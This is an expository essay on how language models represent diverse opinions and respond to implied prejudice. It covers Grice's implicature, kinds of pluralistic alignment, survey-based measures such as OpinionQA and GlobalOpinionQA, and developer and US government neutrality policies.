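# Representing diverse opinions in language models and aligning implied conversation with social norms

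## Opinions, stances and what a conversation implies

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Users ask them questions on which people disagree, and sometimes make prejudiced remarks to them. Researchers who study how these systems handle opinion therefore ask both whose views a model expresses when it answers such questions and how it should reply to prejudice, especially when the user only hints at it.

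A short exchange can contain both a disputed opinion and an implied meaning. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether governments should ban travel from a country where an epidemic has begun. Informed people disagree about that, and the chatbot offers some considerations and leans one way. The user then writes, "Even Chinese food has a name," and adds, "Bit of a difference between food and a virus." Many readers would hear a sneer at Chinese people, though neither sentence contains a slur or a threat. A chatbot that replied cheerfully about regional cuisine would have missed it. I invented the travel question, but Aldayel and Alokaili (2025) took the remark from a collection of posts on X and classed it as implicitly toxic in *EMBRACE*, a study of how people and chatbots reply to implied hostility.

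### Opinion and stance

An opinion is a person's belief or attitude about a topic. A stance is the agreement, disagreement or neutrality that one utterance expresses toward another. Aldayel and Alokaili emphasize this difference because they think much of the earlier work on pluralism in language models blurred it.

A stance is easier to measure than an opinion. If the chatbot answers the food remark with "fair point", a reader can mark the reply as agreement without knowing what produced it. An observer has to infer an opinion from what a person says and does, and the inference can be wrong because people sometimes agree out of politeness or fatigue, or to end the conversation. When Aldayel and Alokaili had annotators label users' messages, the annotators agreed with one another more closely about the user's stance than about whether the message was hostile, openly or by implication.

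Researchers can mostly set aside whether a language model holds opinions. They ask a model the same survey question many times, or read off the probability it gives to each answer, to get an opinion distribution, which is the share each answer receives. A poll gives the same kind of distribution for a population, so the two can be compared even if nothing inside the model resembles a belief.

### How a remark can mean more than its words

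The standard account of hinting comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagined two people discussing a friend who has taken a job in a bank. One asks how he is getting on, and the other answers that he likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". The second speaker has said only that the friend has not been to prison, but has implied something like "he is the sort of man who might steal". Grice called the implied part an implicature.

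Grice's explanation starts from the assumption that conversation is normally a joint effort, in which each party expects the other to contribute what is needed at that point. He called this the Cooperative Principle and divided it into four groups of maxims: Quantity (give as much information as the exchange needs), Quality (do not say what you believe false or lack evidence for), Relation (be relevant) and Manner (be clear, brief and orderly). When a speaker blatantly breaks a maxim but still seems to be cooperating, the listener looks for an unstated thought that would make the contribution reasonable. That thought is the implicature, provided the speaker could expect the listener to find it.

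The listener works from the ordinary meaning of the words, the maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both parties have all of these. They might reason about the food remark as follows.

1. The words state that Chinese food has a name and that food differs from a virus. Both are true, and nobody had doubted either.
2. Taken literally, the remark gives the listener no new information, which breaks a maxim of Quantity. It also has no bearing on travel bans, which breaks the maxim of Relation.
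3. The user shows no sign of wanting to stop talking, so the listener looks for a point.
4. The context supplies an epidemic. Background knowledge supplies the public quarrel over calling the coronavirus the "Chinese virus", and older slurs that tie Chinese people to disease.
5. The remark makes sense if the user thinks that a virus deserves the national label as much as a dish does, and that the disease is somehow the fault of the Chinese. The user can expect a listener to see this and does nothing to prevent it.

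The last step is weak because a different implied thought makes equally good sense of the remark. The user may mean that a national label suits a dish but not a virus, which would make the remark a jab at people who say "Chinese virus". Aldayel and Alokaili explain their own label by saying that the speaker is mocking or criticising the racialised name, which fits an opponent of the name better than a bigot.

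Grice allowed for this. He held that when several explanations would preserve the assumption of cooperation, the implicature is one or another of them, and that the list may be open-ended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gathers objections that go further. One is that Grice's reasoning also yields implicatures that speakers hardly ever intend. From "some athletes smoke" a listener rightly gathers that not all do, but the same steps would show that the speaker means that it is false that several do. Another objection is that speakers can imply things without being cooperative. A defendant who is asked whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery can reply that he took his mother to the hospital that day. He implies that he was elsewhere, and he may be trying to mislead the jury. Jeers also have little to do with the joint pursuit of information. On a rival view,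 listeners rely heavily on familiar practices such as irony, understatement and faint praise, which they pick up from earlier speakers. If that is right, recognizing an insinuation depends a good deal on having met others like it, and a language model's training text might contain many examples of some kinds of insinuation and few of others.

Implied hostility is also easy to deny, because a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a few words ("I only meant that viruses have no nationality"). And since a true statement can imply something false, a filter that checks for factual errors or offensive words will not flag the food remark.

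Replies carry implicatures too, which makes stance harder to label. In another of Grice's examples, a guest at a tea party calls an acquaintance an old bag. After an appalled silence, someone says the weather has been delightful. The guests take this as a rebuke, although the words express no disagreement. A chatbot that changes the subject may produce a similar remark, and a user may take it for disapproval, incomprehension or nothing at all.

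How the reply affects the rest of the conversation depends on what philosophers of language call common ground, the information both parties treat as shared. Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025) apply this idea to chatbots in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*. In the theory they draw on, an assertion is a proposal to add something to the common ground, and once the other party accepts it, later turns build on it. If a chatbot agrees with the food remark or just carries on, the insult may become a shared assumption.

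Sterken and Kirkpatrick also separate ethical alignment, which concerns values such as honesty and harmlessness, from conversational alignment, which concerns human practices for handling context and implied meaning. A model can fail conversationally by not detecting the insinuation in the food remark, or ethically by detecting it and going along with it. Both failures could produce the same reply but would need different remedies.

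### "Implicit" in people and in models

*Implicit Social Cognition* (Greenwald and Banaji, 1995) defines an implicit attitude as a trace of past experience that shapes a person's favourable or unfavourable responses, and that the person cannot identify, or misidentifies, by looking inward. Psychologists who call an attitude implicit therefore don't mean that someone has hinted at it. The paper reviews an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which participants saw a teacher act either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version rated his appearance, accent and mannerisms as less attractive. They believed these traits had made them like him less, unaware that disliking him had made the traits seem less attractive.

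Aldayel and Alokaili cite both Grice and this psychological theory as foundations, but an implied opinion is different from an implicit attitude. An implied opinion is one that the words do not state, so a listener must infer it. Someone who hints that Chinese people are to blame for a disease may know what they think and want the listener to catch it, while someone with an implicit attitude may sincerely deny having it.

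Since self-report cannot measure such attitudes, psychologists turned to indirect measures, which do not ask people to report the attitude. The best known is the Implicit Association Test. It times how quickly people sort words when, for example, flowers share a response key with pleasant things, and again when they share one with unpleasant things. Psychologists have argued ever since about what such tests measure. Greenwald and Lai (2020), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, a later review under the same title, reported that more researchers now use "implicit" to mean "indirectly measured" than tie it to a particular mental process. Greenwald and Banaji had adopted that usage by 2017. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, write that many psychologists now think the scores reflect pairings that recur in a person's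 surroundings more than deep personal prejudice.

Only the narrower meaning is safe to use for a language model. A model can describe its own attitudes, but that description is more output, and researchers have no settled way to treat it as introspection, so they judge the model by its behaviour. Implicit bias in a model is a systematic association or difference in treatment that appears when nobody asks about bias directly, so it differs from explicit bias in how the researcher asks.

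*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether indirect and open measures of attitudes agree. Straattaal is a street variety of Dutch that borrows words from Sranan, Papiamento, English and other languages, and many Dutch speakers associate it with migrant communities. Among 83 people, scores on the Implicit Association Test correlated only weakly with the same people's open ratings (0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match). For seven language models, an indirect word-pairing test and open ratings correlated at 0.58, even when the test did not name the groups. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the human correlation is across individuals and the model correlation is across a few models and instructions. Still, the 0.58 correlation suggests that the two ways of asking a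 model draw on the same learned associations.

The researchers then gave 40 people the word-pairing test, which was built for models. In 100 of the 160 completed tests, every answer was stereotypical, as if participants had spotted the pattern and applied it on purpose, even though the test was indirect. Apsel and Jones caution that a model that scores lower on such a test may be less biased, or may only do better on that test.

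### What people do and what they think should be done

A social norm is a shared expectation in a group about what people should say or do in a situation. Social psychologists distinguish descriptive norms (what people do) from injunctive norms (what people think should be done). The two can differ. On a forum where most readers scroll past a snide comment about immigrants, silence is the descriptive norm, even if those readers think someone should object.

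Grice faced this gap himself. He took it as an empirical fact that people mostly follow his maxims because they learned to as children. He wanted to establish the stronger claim that following them is reasonable and that people should not abandon the practice, but he admitted he was unsure whether he could.

Aldayel and Alokaili use an injunctive norm, one about how people should reply. They presume that a reply should disagree with a toxic remark, whether the hostility is open or implied, so disagreement is the expected stance. They cite Grice, but his maxims offer little support because he framed them around the effective exchange of information. He set apart other maxims that he called "aesthetic, social, or moral", such as "Be polite", and his Cooperative Principle doesn't require a listener to oppose a slur. That requirement needs another justification, which leaves open the question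 of which norms a conversational agent should follow. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) addresses this question directly, proposing ideal norms of conversation and exploring how to apply them in different domains of discourse.

### How developers shape a model's answers

The gap between what people do and what they approve of matters in practice because a model's training starts with what people have written. Developers first build a base model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers, or weights, which they tune until it predicts the next word or word fragment well across a vast collection of text. A base model continues a text in whatever way its training text makes likely, so after a snide remark it may well produce another. Developers then train the model further to make it helpful and safe, which is called post-training. This includes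 fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers adjust the first model so that the second scores its answers higher. Developers and users can also steer a model without changing its weights by prompting it, which means putting instructions into the text that the model continues, for instance to answer as a retired farmer would.

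Fine-tuning every weight takes a great deal of memory, so researchers often train low-rank adapters instead (the usual abbreviation is LoRA). They freeze a large table of weights $W$ and learn a correction to it, the product of two thin tables $B$ and $A$, so that the model computes with

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is small, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank is 16, $W$ holds about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter holds 131,072, less than one percent as many. A researcher can keep one base model and train a separate adapter for each group whose opinions the model should express, or for each norm.

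### Two tasks

A model answering the travel question should represent people's opinions fairly. It could give one answer that sets out every reasonable position, or vary its answers to match the proportions of opinions in a population. Evidence about what people think is central to both approaches, and a survey can supply much of it.

To respond well to the food remark, a model must recognise the implied opinion and reply in line with social norms. A survey of how people respond to such remarks would not show how the model should reply. Even if four in ten people would laugh along, few would want a chatbot that did so four times in ten. Training a model to disagree with anything that resembles prejudice is not enough either, because if the user was mocking the phrase "Chinese virus", the model would scold them for objecting to racism.

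## Deciding whose views to represent and which to oppose

Before anyone can measure whether a model represents opinions fairly, they have to decide what fair representation means. A developer has to choose what the model should do when people disagree, whose disagreement counts, and which views it should leave out or argue against. Every later test depends on these choices, so the same model can score well under one sensible choice and badly under another.

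### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, separated three aims that people had been calling by one name.

Overton pluralism aims for a single response that sets out all the reasonable views on a question. The name comes from the Overton window, political scientists' term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as correct if someone can verify it conclusively or if the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. It counts as merely reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. If $W(x)$ is the set of reasonable answers to a question $x$, an Overton-pluralistic model conveys everything in $W(x)$ and nothing outside it.

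Steerable pluralism means that when someone asks a model a question and names a perspective, such as a culture, a school of thought or a value, the model's answer should faithfully reflect that perspective.

Distributional pluralism is the aim that a model's answers vary in the proportions found in a population. For a population $G$, the model should be as likely to give each answer $y$ as the people in $G$ are:

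$$P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) \approx P_G(y \mid x).$$

The three aims require different outputs even when everyone accepts the same survey. On the travel-ban question, for example, a survey might find that 60% of a population favour a ban, 30% would rather test and quarantine travellers, and 10% oppose any restriction.

An Overton-pluralistic chatbot describes all three positions to every user. Its developer uses the survey only to decide whether the 10% position is common enough to count as reasonable. A developer who required 15% support would drop that position unless the evidence favoured it. Listing the positions together can make them seem equally supported, so Sorensen and colleagues propose that the model state how much support each one has.

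A steerable chatbot told to answer as someone who values free movement above everything else should oppose all restrictions, although nine people in ten disagree. If it is told to answer as a retired farmer, the right answer depends on what retired farmers think. They may well disagree among themselves, and then no single answer represents them faithfully.

A distributionally pluralistic chatbot gives one position at a time. Over 1,000 conversations it should support the ban in about 600, testing in 300 and open borders in 100. A researcher piloting a survey needs this, but it would serve a worried traveller badly, who would hear one view, picked by chance, and might never learn of the others.

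Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, discuss a question about car-free streets in much the same way. They warn that success at one aim is no evidence of success at another. A model can produce many different answers that nobody in the population holds, and it can change its answer for each group by repeating stereotypes. Reviewing work up to October 2026, they found 29 papers that specified both an aim and a real human population to check it against. Only four addressed Overton pluralism, and none of those four broke down results by country or social group.

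### Choosing the population

No single distribution can match two groups that disagree. Suppose 80% of one group favour the travel ban and 20% of another do. If a model favours it with probability $p$, its errors for the two groups are $|p-0.8|$ and $|p-0.2|$, and

$$|p-0.8| + |p-0.2| \ge 0.6.$$

The model therefore misrepresents at least one group by 30 percentage points or more. Setting $p$ to 0.5 misrepresents both groups by 30 points. A larger model or more survey data would not help, because the error comes from the disagreement between the groups.

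A model can avoid this by keeping a separate distribution for each group, but then it needs information about which group it is answering for. Sorensen and colleagues add that broad labels can hide differences among the people they describe. Checking only the overall distribution can also miss errors within groups. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a model that swaps two groups, answering 20% for the first and 80% for the second when the true figures are 80% and 20%. If the groups are the same size, the overall distribution is correct at 50/50, but the answer for each group is off by 60 points.

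When a developer does want one overall distribution, it is a weighted average of the groups:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_g w_g \, P(y \mid x, g),$$

where $w_g$ is the weight of group $g$. The formula assumes that every person belongs to exactly one group. Pollsters normally set each weight to the group's share of the population, but that is a decision too. Suppose people with family in the affected country make up 5% of residents, and 20% of them favour the ban, against 70% of everyone else. Headcount weights put support at 67.5%, and equal weights for the two groups put it at 45%, so the majority flips without anyone changing their mind. Equal weights count each member of the small group 19 times as heavily as anyone else, which is hard to defend as a picture of national opinion. Headcount weights leave the small group almost invisible on a policy that falls mainly on them. The data are also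 thin. A survey of 1,000 residents would include about 50 people from that group, which gives its 20% figure a margin of error of roughly 11 points.

Someone also has to decide who belongs to the population. Countries are convenient because pollsters already survey them, but one chatbot may serve dozens of countries. A developer could use its own customers, though they are self-selected and change as the product does. Either choice can miss people whom the answers affect. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls them indirect stakeholders, such as patients whose doctor uses a model to write clinical notes. Chinese people are also indirect stakeholders when a user makes the remark about food and a virus, even if they never use the chatbot. Ziems and colleagues know of no formula for choosing among indirect stakeholders,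 but they suggest asking who has little say in the design and who is most likely to be harmed.

If nobody chooses whose views a model should represent, the default is the annotators who rank answers during post-training. Their rankings may not reflect their own views, because the managers and clients who commission the work often decide which values annotators should prioritize.

### Mirroring opinion or upholding a standard

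After choosing which population to represent, a developer still has to decide whether the model should reproduce what people think and do or meet some standard. This is the earlier distinction between descriptive and injunctive norms, and the right choice depends on the use. A researcher who simulates a survey needs the model to reproduce people's mistakes and prejudices. Someone who asks whether vaccines cause autism needs the answer the evidence supports, however many people believe otherwise.

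Post-training pushes models toward a standard, because annotators reward answers they approve of. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how this affects a model's ability to predict people. They tested 120 pairs of open-weight models, each made up of a base model and a post-trained version from the same provider, on 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. In these games, people divided a sum of money, decided whether to believe a seller, haggled over a price, or played one of two classic games of cooperation and coordination. The researchers gave each model the rules and the history up to a decision, and recorded the probability it assigned to each permitted choice. They then checked which model's probabilities correlated better with what people had done, leaving out pairs in which either model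 put little probability on the permitted choices or neither predicted people reasonably well.

Base models won 213 of the 235 remaining comparisons. They still won by five to one when both models received identical plain text, so the format of the instructions does not explain the result.

The result reversed when there was no history to react to. On 2,416 games that people played only once, post-trained models beat base models in 57 comparisons and lost in 14. On choices between lotteries they won 62 to 28. Within the bargaining game, post-trained models won 61 to 32 on the first round, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on. In the one-shot games, people's choices were fairly close to what game theory recommends (a correlation of 0.62), and so were the post-trained models' predictions. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes a model predict the conduct people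 endorse. Those predictions are accurate until people start to bluff, bear grudges and retaliate. A general loss of ability would not explain the pattern, since the post-trained models clearly did better when there was no history.

These were games and not opinions, the human players faced language models as opponents, and the best commercial models were not included because their base versions are not public. Shapira and colleagues do cite an earlier study in which post-trained models predicted survey answers much worse than base models did. The mechanism they propose would apply to opinions as well. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the ideal end point of training is

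$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model's distribution, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose a base model reproduces the 60/30/10 split on the travel ban exactly, and annotators like answers in favour of the ban enough to make the exponential factor 4 for those answers and 1 for the others. The trained model then gives 86%, 11% and 4%. Nobody has to want the minority views removed for this to happen.

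A developer who wants a model both to predict people and to set them a good example is therefore asking for two different distributions.

### Where representation should stop

Under distributional pluralism, a model expresses common opinions often even when they are harmful, a problem Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest restricting the model to reasonable answers, as in Overton pluralism. But their definition lets an answer count as reasonable because many people agree with it, so a widespread prejudice would pass. The "top-down restrictions" they also allow, such as safety rules, would have to exclude it, because polling alone could not.

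A model can still discuss a view that falls outside the boundary. It can report what share of a population believes that immigrants carry disease, explain where the belief came from, or write a bigoted character into a novel. The boundary rules out offering the belief as one of several reasonable answers, or agreeing with a user who voices it.

There is a good case for keeping the norm against dehumanising speech fixed, regardless of public opinion or the user's own group. Such speech often targets minorities, who would be outvoted if opinions were weighted by headcount. The harm also falls on individuals, and nine polite conversations with other people do not compensate the person who gets a sneer about their nationality in the tenth. Part of the reason for representing diverse opinions is that everyone's view deserves a hearing, which dehumanising remarks deny to some people. The philosopher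 John Rawls similarly limited his defence of pluralism to doctrines whose adherents are willing to treat others as free and equal.

The main objection to letting developers set the norm is the power it gives them. Ziems and colleagues point out that developers' values enter a model through choices that look purely technical, such as how to filter training text for quality, and that most users have little control over the result. A few companies would be setting one norm for societies whose norms differ. It is also hard to decide which statements to rule out. One question OpenAI wrote to test ChatGPT for political bias begins "Our country is being invaded" and asks why the military does not secure the border. Some people would hear that as dehumanising migrants and others as overheated language about a policy. A developer who rules it out also rules out a position with many supporters. A later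 section examines how often models object to legitimate speech.

I find these objections persuasive about who should write the rule and how broad it should be, but they don't convince me that there should be no rule. Without one, the training text and the annotators' habits determine which views the model represents or opposes, and nobody can inspect how. If the developer published a narrow norm that covered speech treating a group as less than human, but not views on immigration policy, outsiders would at least have something definite to test and criticise.

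### What developers have committed to

OpenAI's stated position is that "ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction". OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, made by wording each of 100 topics in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A second model grades each reply from 0 to 1, where lower is better. It looks for five faults:

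- dismissing the user's political viewpoint;
- amplifying that viewpoint;
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist;
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason.

GPT-5, which was new at the time, scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's previous models. Charged liberal questions skewed the answers more than charged conservative ones did. The questions were in US English. The grader was itself a version of GPT-5, so it may have missed faults it shared with the models it graded.

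The fourth fault depends on the word "legitimate", which serves the same purpose as "reasonable" does for Sorensen and colleagues and is just as hard to define. The first two faults leave few ways to reply to the food remark. A chatbot that agrees with an insult amplifies it, and one that puts the user's words in scare quotes is dismissive. It can still say plainly that a virus has no nationality and that blaming Chinese people for one is unfair.

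OpenAI publishes its wider rules in the Model Spec. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules from an earlier version. Under those rules, models should avoid hateful content directed at protected groups, and they should take an objective point of view, which is a user-level default that users can change. The first rule sets a limit that users cannot change, while the second produces something close to Overton pluralism by default and lets users steer the model away from it. OpenAI is not trying to match the opinions of any population.

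Anthropic, which makes Claude, takes a similar position but measures it differently. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes giving the model the same task from opposite political sides, such as writing an essay for a policy and one against it, and comparing the replies for depth, engagement and quality. This comparison can reveal unequal treatment that a grader might miss when it sees one reply alone, though two equally poor essays would also count as even-handed. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to keep its opinions on the most divisive issues to itself by default, and to be able to make the strongest case for views it does not hold.

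### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government has addressed this question through its purchasing rules. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two conditions for language models bought by federal agencies. The models must be truthful on factual questions and admit uncertainty, and they must be politically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) contains the White House budget office's instructions for carrying out the order. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to change their purchasing policies, and the instructions lapse after two years unless the office extends them.

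The order is still in force, but some of the contract language implementing it has weakened. The General Services Administration, which manages purchasing for much of the government, first proposed that contractors make "commercial efforts" to comply. In June 2026 it proposed that they "ensure" compliance (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). The version that took effect on October 19 calls only for "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity, and drops the ban on building in partisan judgments. Officials may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The Pentagon told its buyers on October 20 that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

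None of these documents gives a workable test of what counts as ideological. The order's one example of an "ideological dogma" was diversity, equity and inclusion, which many Americans support, so the order took a side in an ongoing dispute while asking for neutrality. Vought's version left the example out. The General Services Administration included it again in its March 2026 draft and dropped it in June, according to Pullin and colleagues. In *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that "ideological content" could become code for whatever the government dislikes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause gave officials less room to use the term that way than the drafts had.

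The order does respond to something users notice. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors, which found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral. Asking users means that no official has to define ideology. But this method can still penalise a true statement that sounds partisan, and the result depends on which users the researchers ask.

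### Asking the public

Public consultation could take some of these decisions away from companies and officials. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran Collective Constitutional AI, which asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. About half of the ideas overlapped with the rules Anthropic had written itself. The organisers kept proposals that won support across groups that otherwise voted differently, and left out those that split the groups, such as proposals on whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty. This is a sensible way to find rules that people broadly accept, including rules against abuse, but it doesn't help with questions that divide them.

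OpenAI later ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reported that the participants were not yet representative but had prompted some changes to the Model Spec. In both exercises, the company decided whom to ask and what to do with the answers.

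## Measuring whose opinions a model expresses

Once a developer has chosen a population, opinion polls can show what its members think. Pollsters have long asked about guns, religion and immigration, and they record how people of different ages, faiths and incomes answer. Most attempts to measure whose opinions a model expresses start with these poll questions. Critics mostly ask whether a questionnaire written for people measures anything stable in a model.

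### From a survey question to a score

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set out the procedure that many later studies adapt. They built a dataset, OpinionQA, from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions, along with the answers people gave and details such as their age, religion and party. For each question, the researchers:

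1. labelled the answers A, B, C and so on, keeping the pollsters' order (for example, from "A great deal" to "Not at all");
2. gave the question to the model without any hint about whose view to take;
3. recorded the probability that the model assigned to each letter as the next piece of text, and ignored anything else it might have written;
4. set aside the probability of "Refused" and rescaled the rest to add up to 1, which gave the model's opinion distribution;
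5. calculated the human opinion distribution for the whole sample and for each of 60 US groups, using Pew's weights to correct for sampling bias;
6. compared the model's distribution with each human one.

Suppose a model gives the four substantive answers probabilities of 0.36, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.06. It gives 0.08 to "Refused" and the remaining 0.20 to text that is not an option. Dividing each of the four substantive probabilities by their total, 0.72, gives 0.50, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.08. The refusal rate is 0.08 divided by 0.80, the total for all five options, or 10%. Santurkar and colleagues compared refusals separately because a refusal has no place on a scale from "A great deal" to "Not at all".

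The order of the answers matters in the comparison. If everyone in a poll answered "A great deal", a model that always answered "A fair amount" would be closer to them than one that always answered "Not at all". The researchers therefore numbered the answers from 1 to $N$ and used the Wasserstein distance, the least probability-times-distance that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The largest possible distance is $N-1$, so the alignment score over a set of questions $Q$ is

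$$A(D_1, D_2; Q) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{WD(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N_q - 1}\right).$$

A score of 1 is a perfect match. A model's representativeness for a population is its alignment score with that population when the prompt names no group.

### One score, two failures

Suppose people's answers to a four-option question split 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. One model reverses this, so its answers split 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Another always gives the most common answer, so its split is 1, 0, 0 and 0.

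For ordered answers, the Wasserstein distance is the sum of the gaps between running totals. The people's running totals after the first three answers are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. For the reversed model they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the distance is

$$0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0.$$

For the one-answer model they are 1, 1 and 1, so the distance is

$$0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0.$$

Both models therefore score $1 - 1/3 = 0.667$, although they fail in different ways, and a developer who saw only the score would not know which problem to fix. The reversed model expresses every view but presents the majority view as a minority view, since 70% of people chose one of the first two answers and the model gives those answers only 30%. The one-answer model gets the most common answer right but never expresses the views of the other 60%.

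A model that gave each answer a probability of 0.25 would do better than either. Its running totals are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which give a distance of 0.5 and a score of 0.833. In this case, a model could get a score that can sound impressive just by guessing at random.

### What OpinionQA showed in 2023

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now long out of date. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the US public as a whole than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

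The base models came closest to people with moderate politics and lower incomes. OpenAI's models with human-feedback training leaned towards liberal, educated and wealthier people. The scores show what that shift involved:

| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
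| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Every group in the table had a worse match with text-davinci-003. The score for very liberal people fell about half as far as the score for very conservative people, which is the only sense in which the model leaned liberal.

Part of the general decline probably came from the model's answers becoming less varied. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, like the one-answer model in the example. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which is higher than any large group of Democrats would give him. When the researchers exaggerated each group's most common answer, the model matched liberals and moderates much better. It expressed the typical liberal answer but not the disagreement among liberals.

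All nine models poorly reflected the opinions of people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and frequent churchgoers. OpenAI had reported that almost none of the workers who rated answers for an earlier model were 65 or older. This is consistent with the result for older people but does not prove the cause, because OpenAI has not published the data behind its commercial models.

The researchers also tested steerability by telling the models to answer as a member of one of 22 groups, on 500 especially contentious questions. Most models then matched the group's opinions better, but they improved by similar amounts for every group, so the gaps between groups remained. The test favored the models, since the researchers tried three ways of describing the group and kept the best result for each question. No model's answers were closest to the same people's on every topic, and the models that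 leaned liberal overall were closer to conservatives on religion.

Santurkar and colleagues warned developers against training models to raise the score, since a perfect match with a population would include its prejudices.

### Comparing countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, an academic survey that covers dozens of countries. They tested one Anthropic model and used a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with midpoint $m_i = (p_i + q_i)/2$, it is

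$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}}.$$

The similarity score is 1 minus this distance. In the worked example, the reversed model scores 0.61 and the one-answer model 0.37, so this measure distinguishes two failures that receive the same Wasserstein score. But it ignores the order of the answers, so confusing "agree" with "strongly agree" lowers the score as much as confusing it with "strongly disagree".

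The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Like text-davinci-003, it often put too much probability on a single answer. For example, when asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, it gave the economy a probability of about 1%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians surveyed chose the economy.

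When Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from a particular country would answer, its responses became more similar to that country's, but sometimes reflected stereotypes. About 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, and 42% called it acceptable. Answering as a Russian, the model assigned these views probabilities of 74% and 0.5%. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's responses most similar to those of people who speak those languages.

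Translation worked better in a later study. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked eight models to state the percentage for each answer to 144 questions from the World Values Survey. Using the language of the local questionnaire improved the match in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. GPT-5's score for China rose from 0.835 in English to 0.860 in Chinese, but telling it in English to answer as a Chinese person raised the score more, to 0.895. The result could differ from the earlier one because the models were newer than Anthropic's 2023 model, because the translations came from the survey itself, or because the models stated percentages instead of picking letters.

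GPT-5 had the highest average score across 66 countries, at 0.862, but scores varied widely between countries. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt, and it was no closer to China than American models tended to be.

Some countries are also easier to match because their people give answers close to the world average. Liu and colleagues allowed for this by scoring the average of all countries' answers as if it were a model. DeepSeek-R1's answers were close to those from Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, but the world average was closer to all three.

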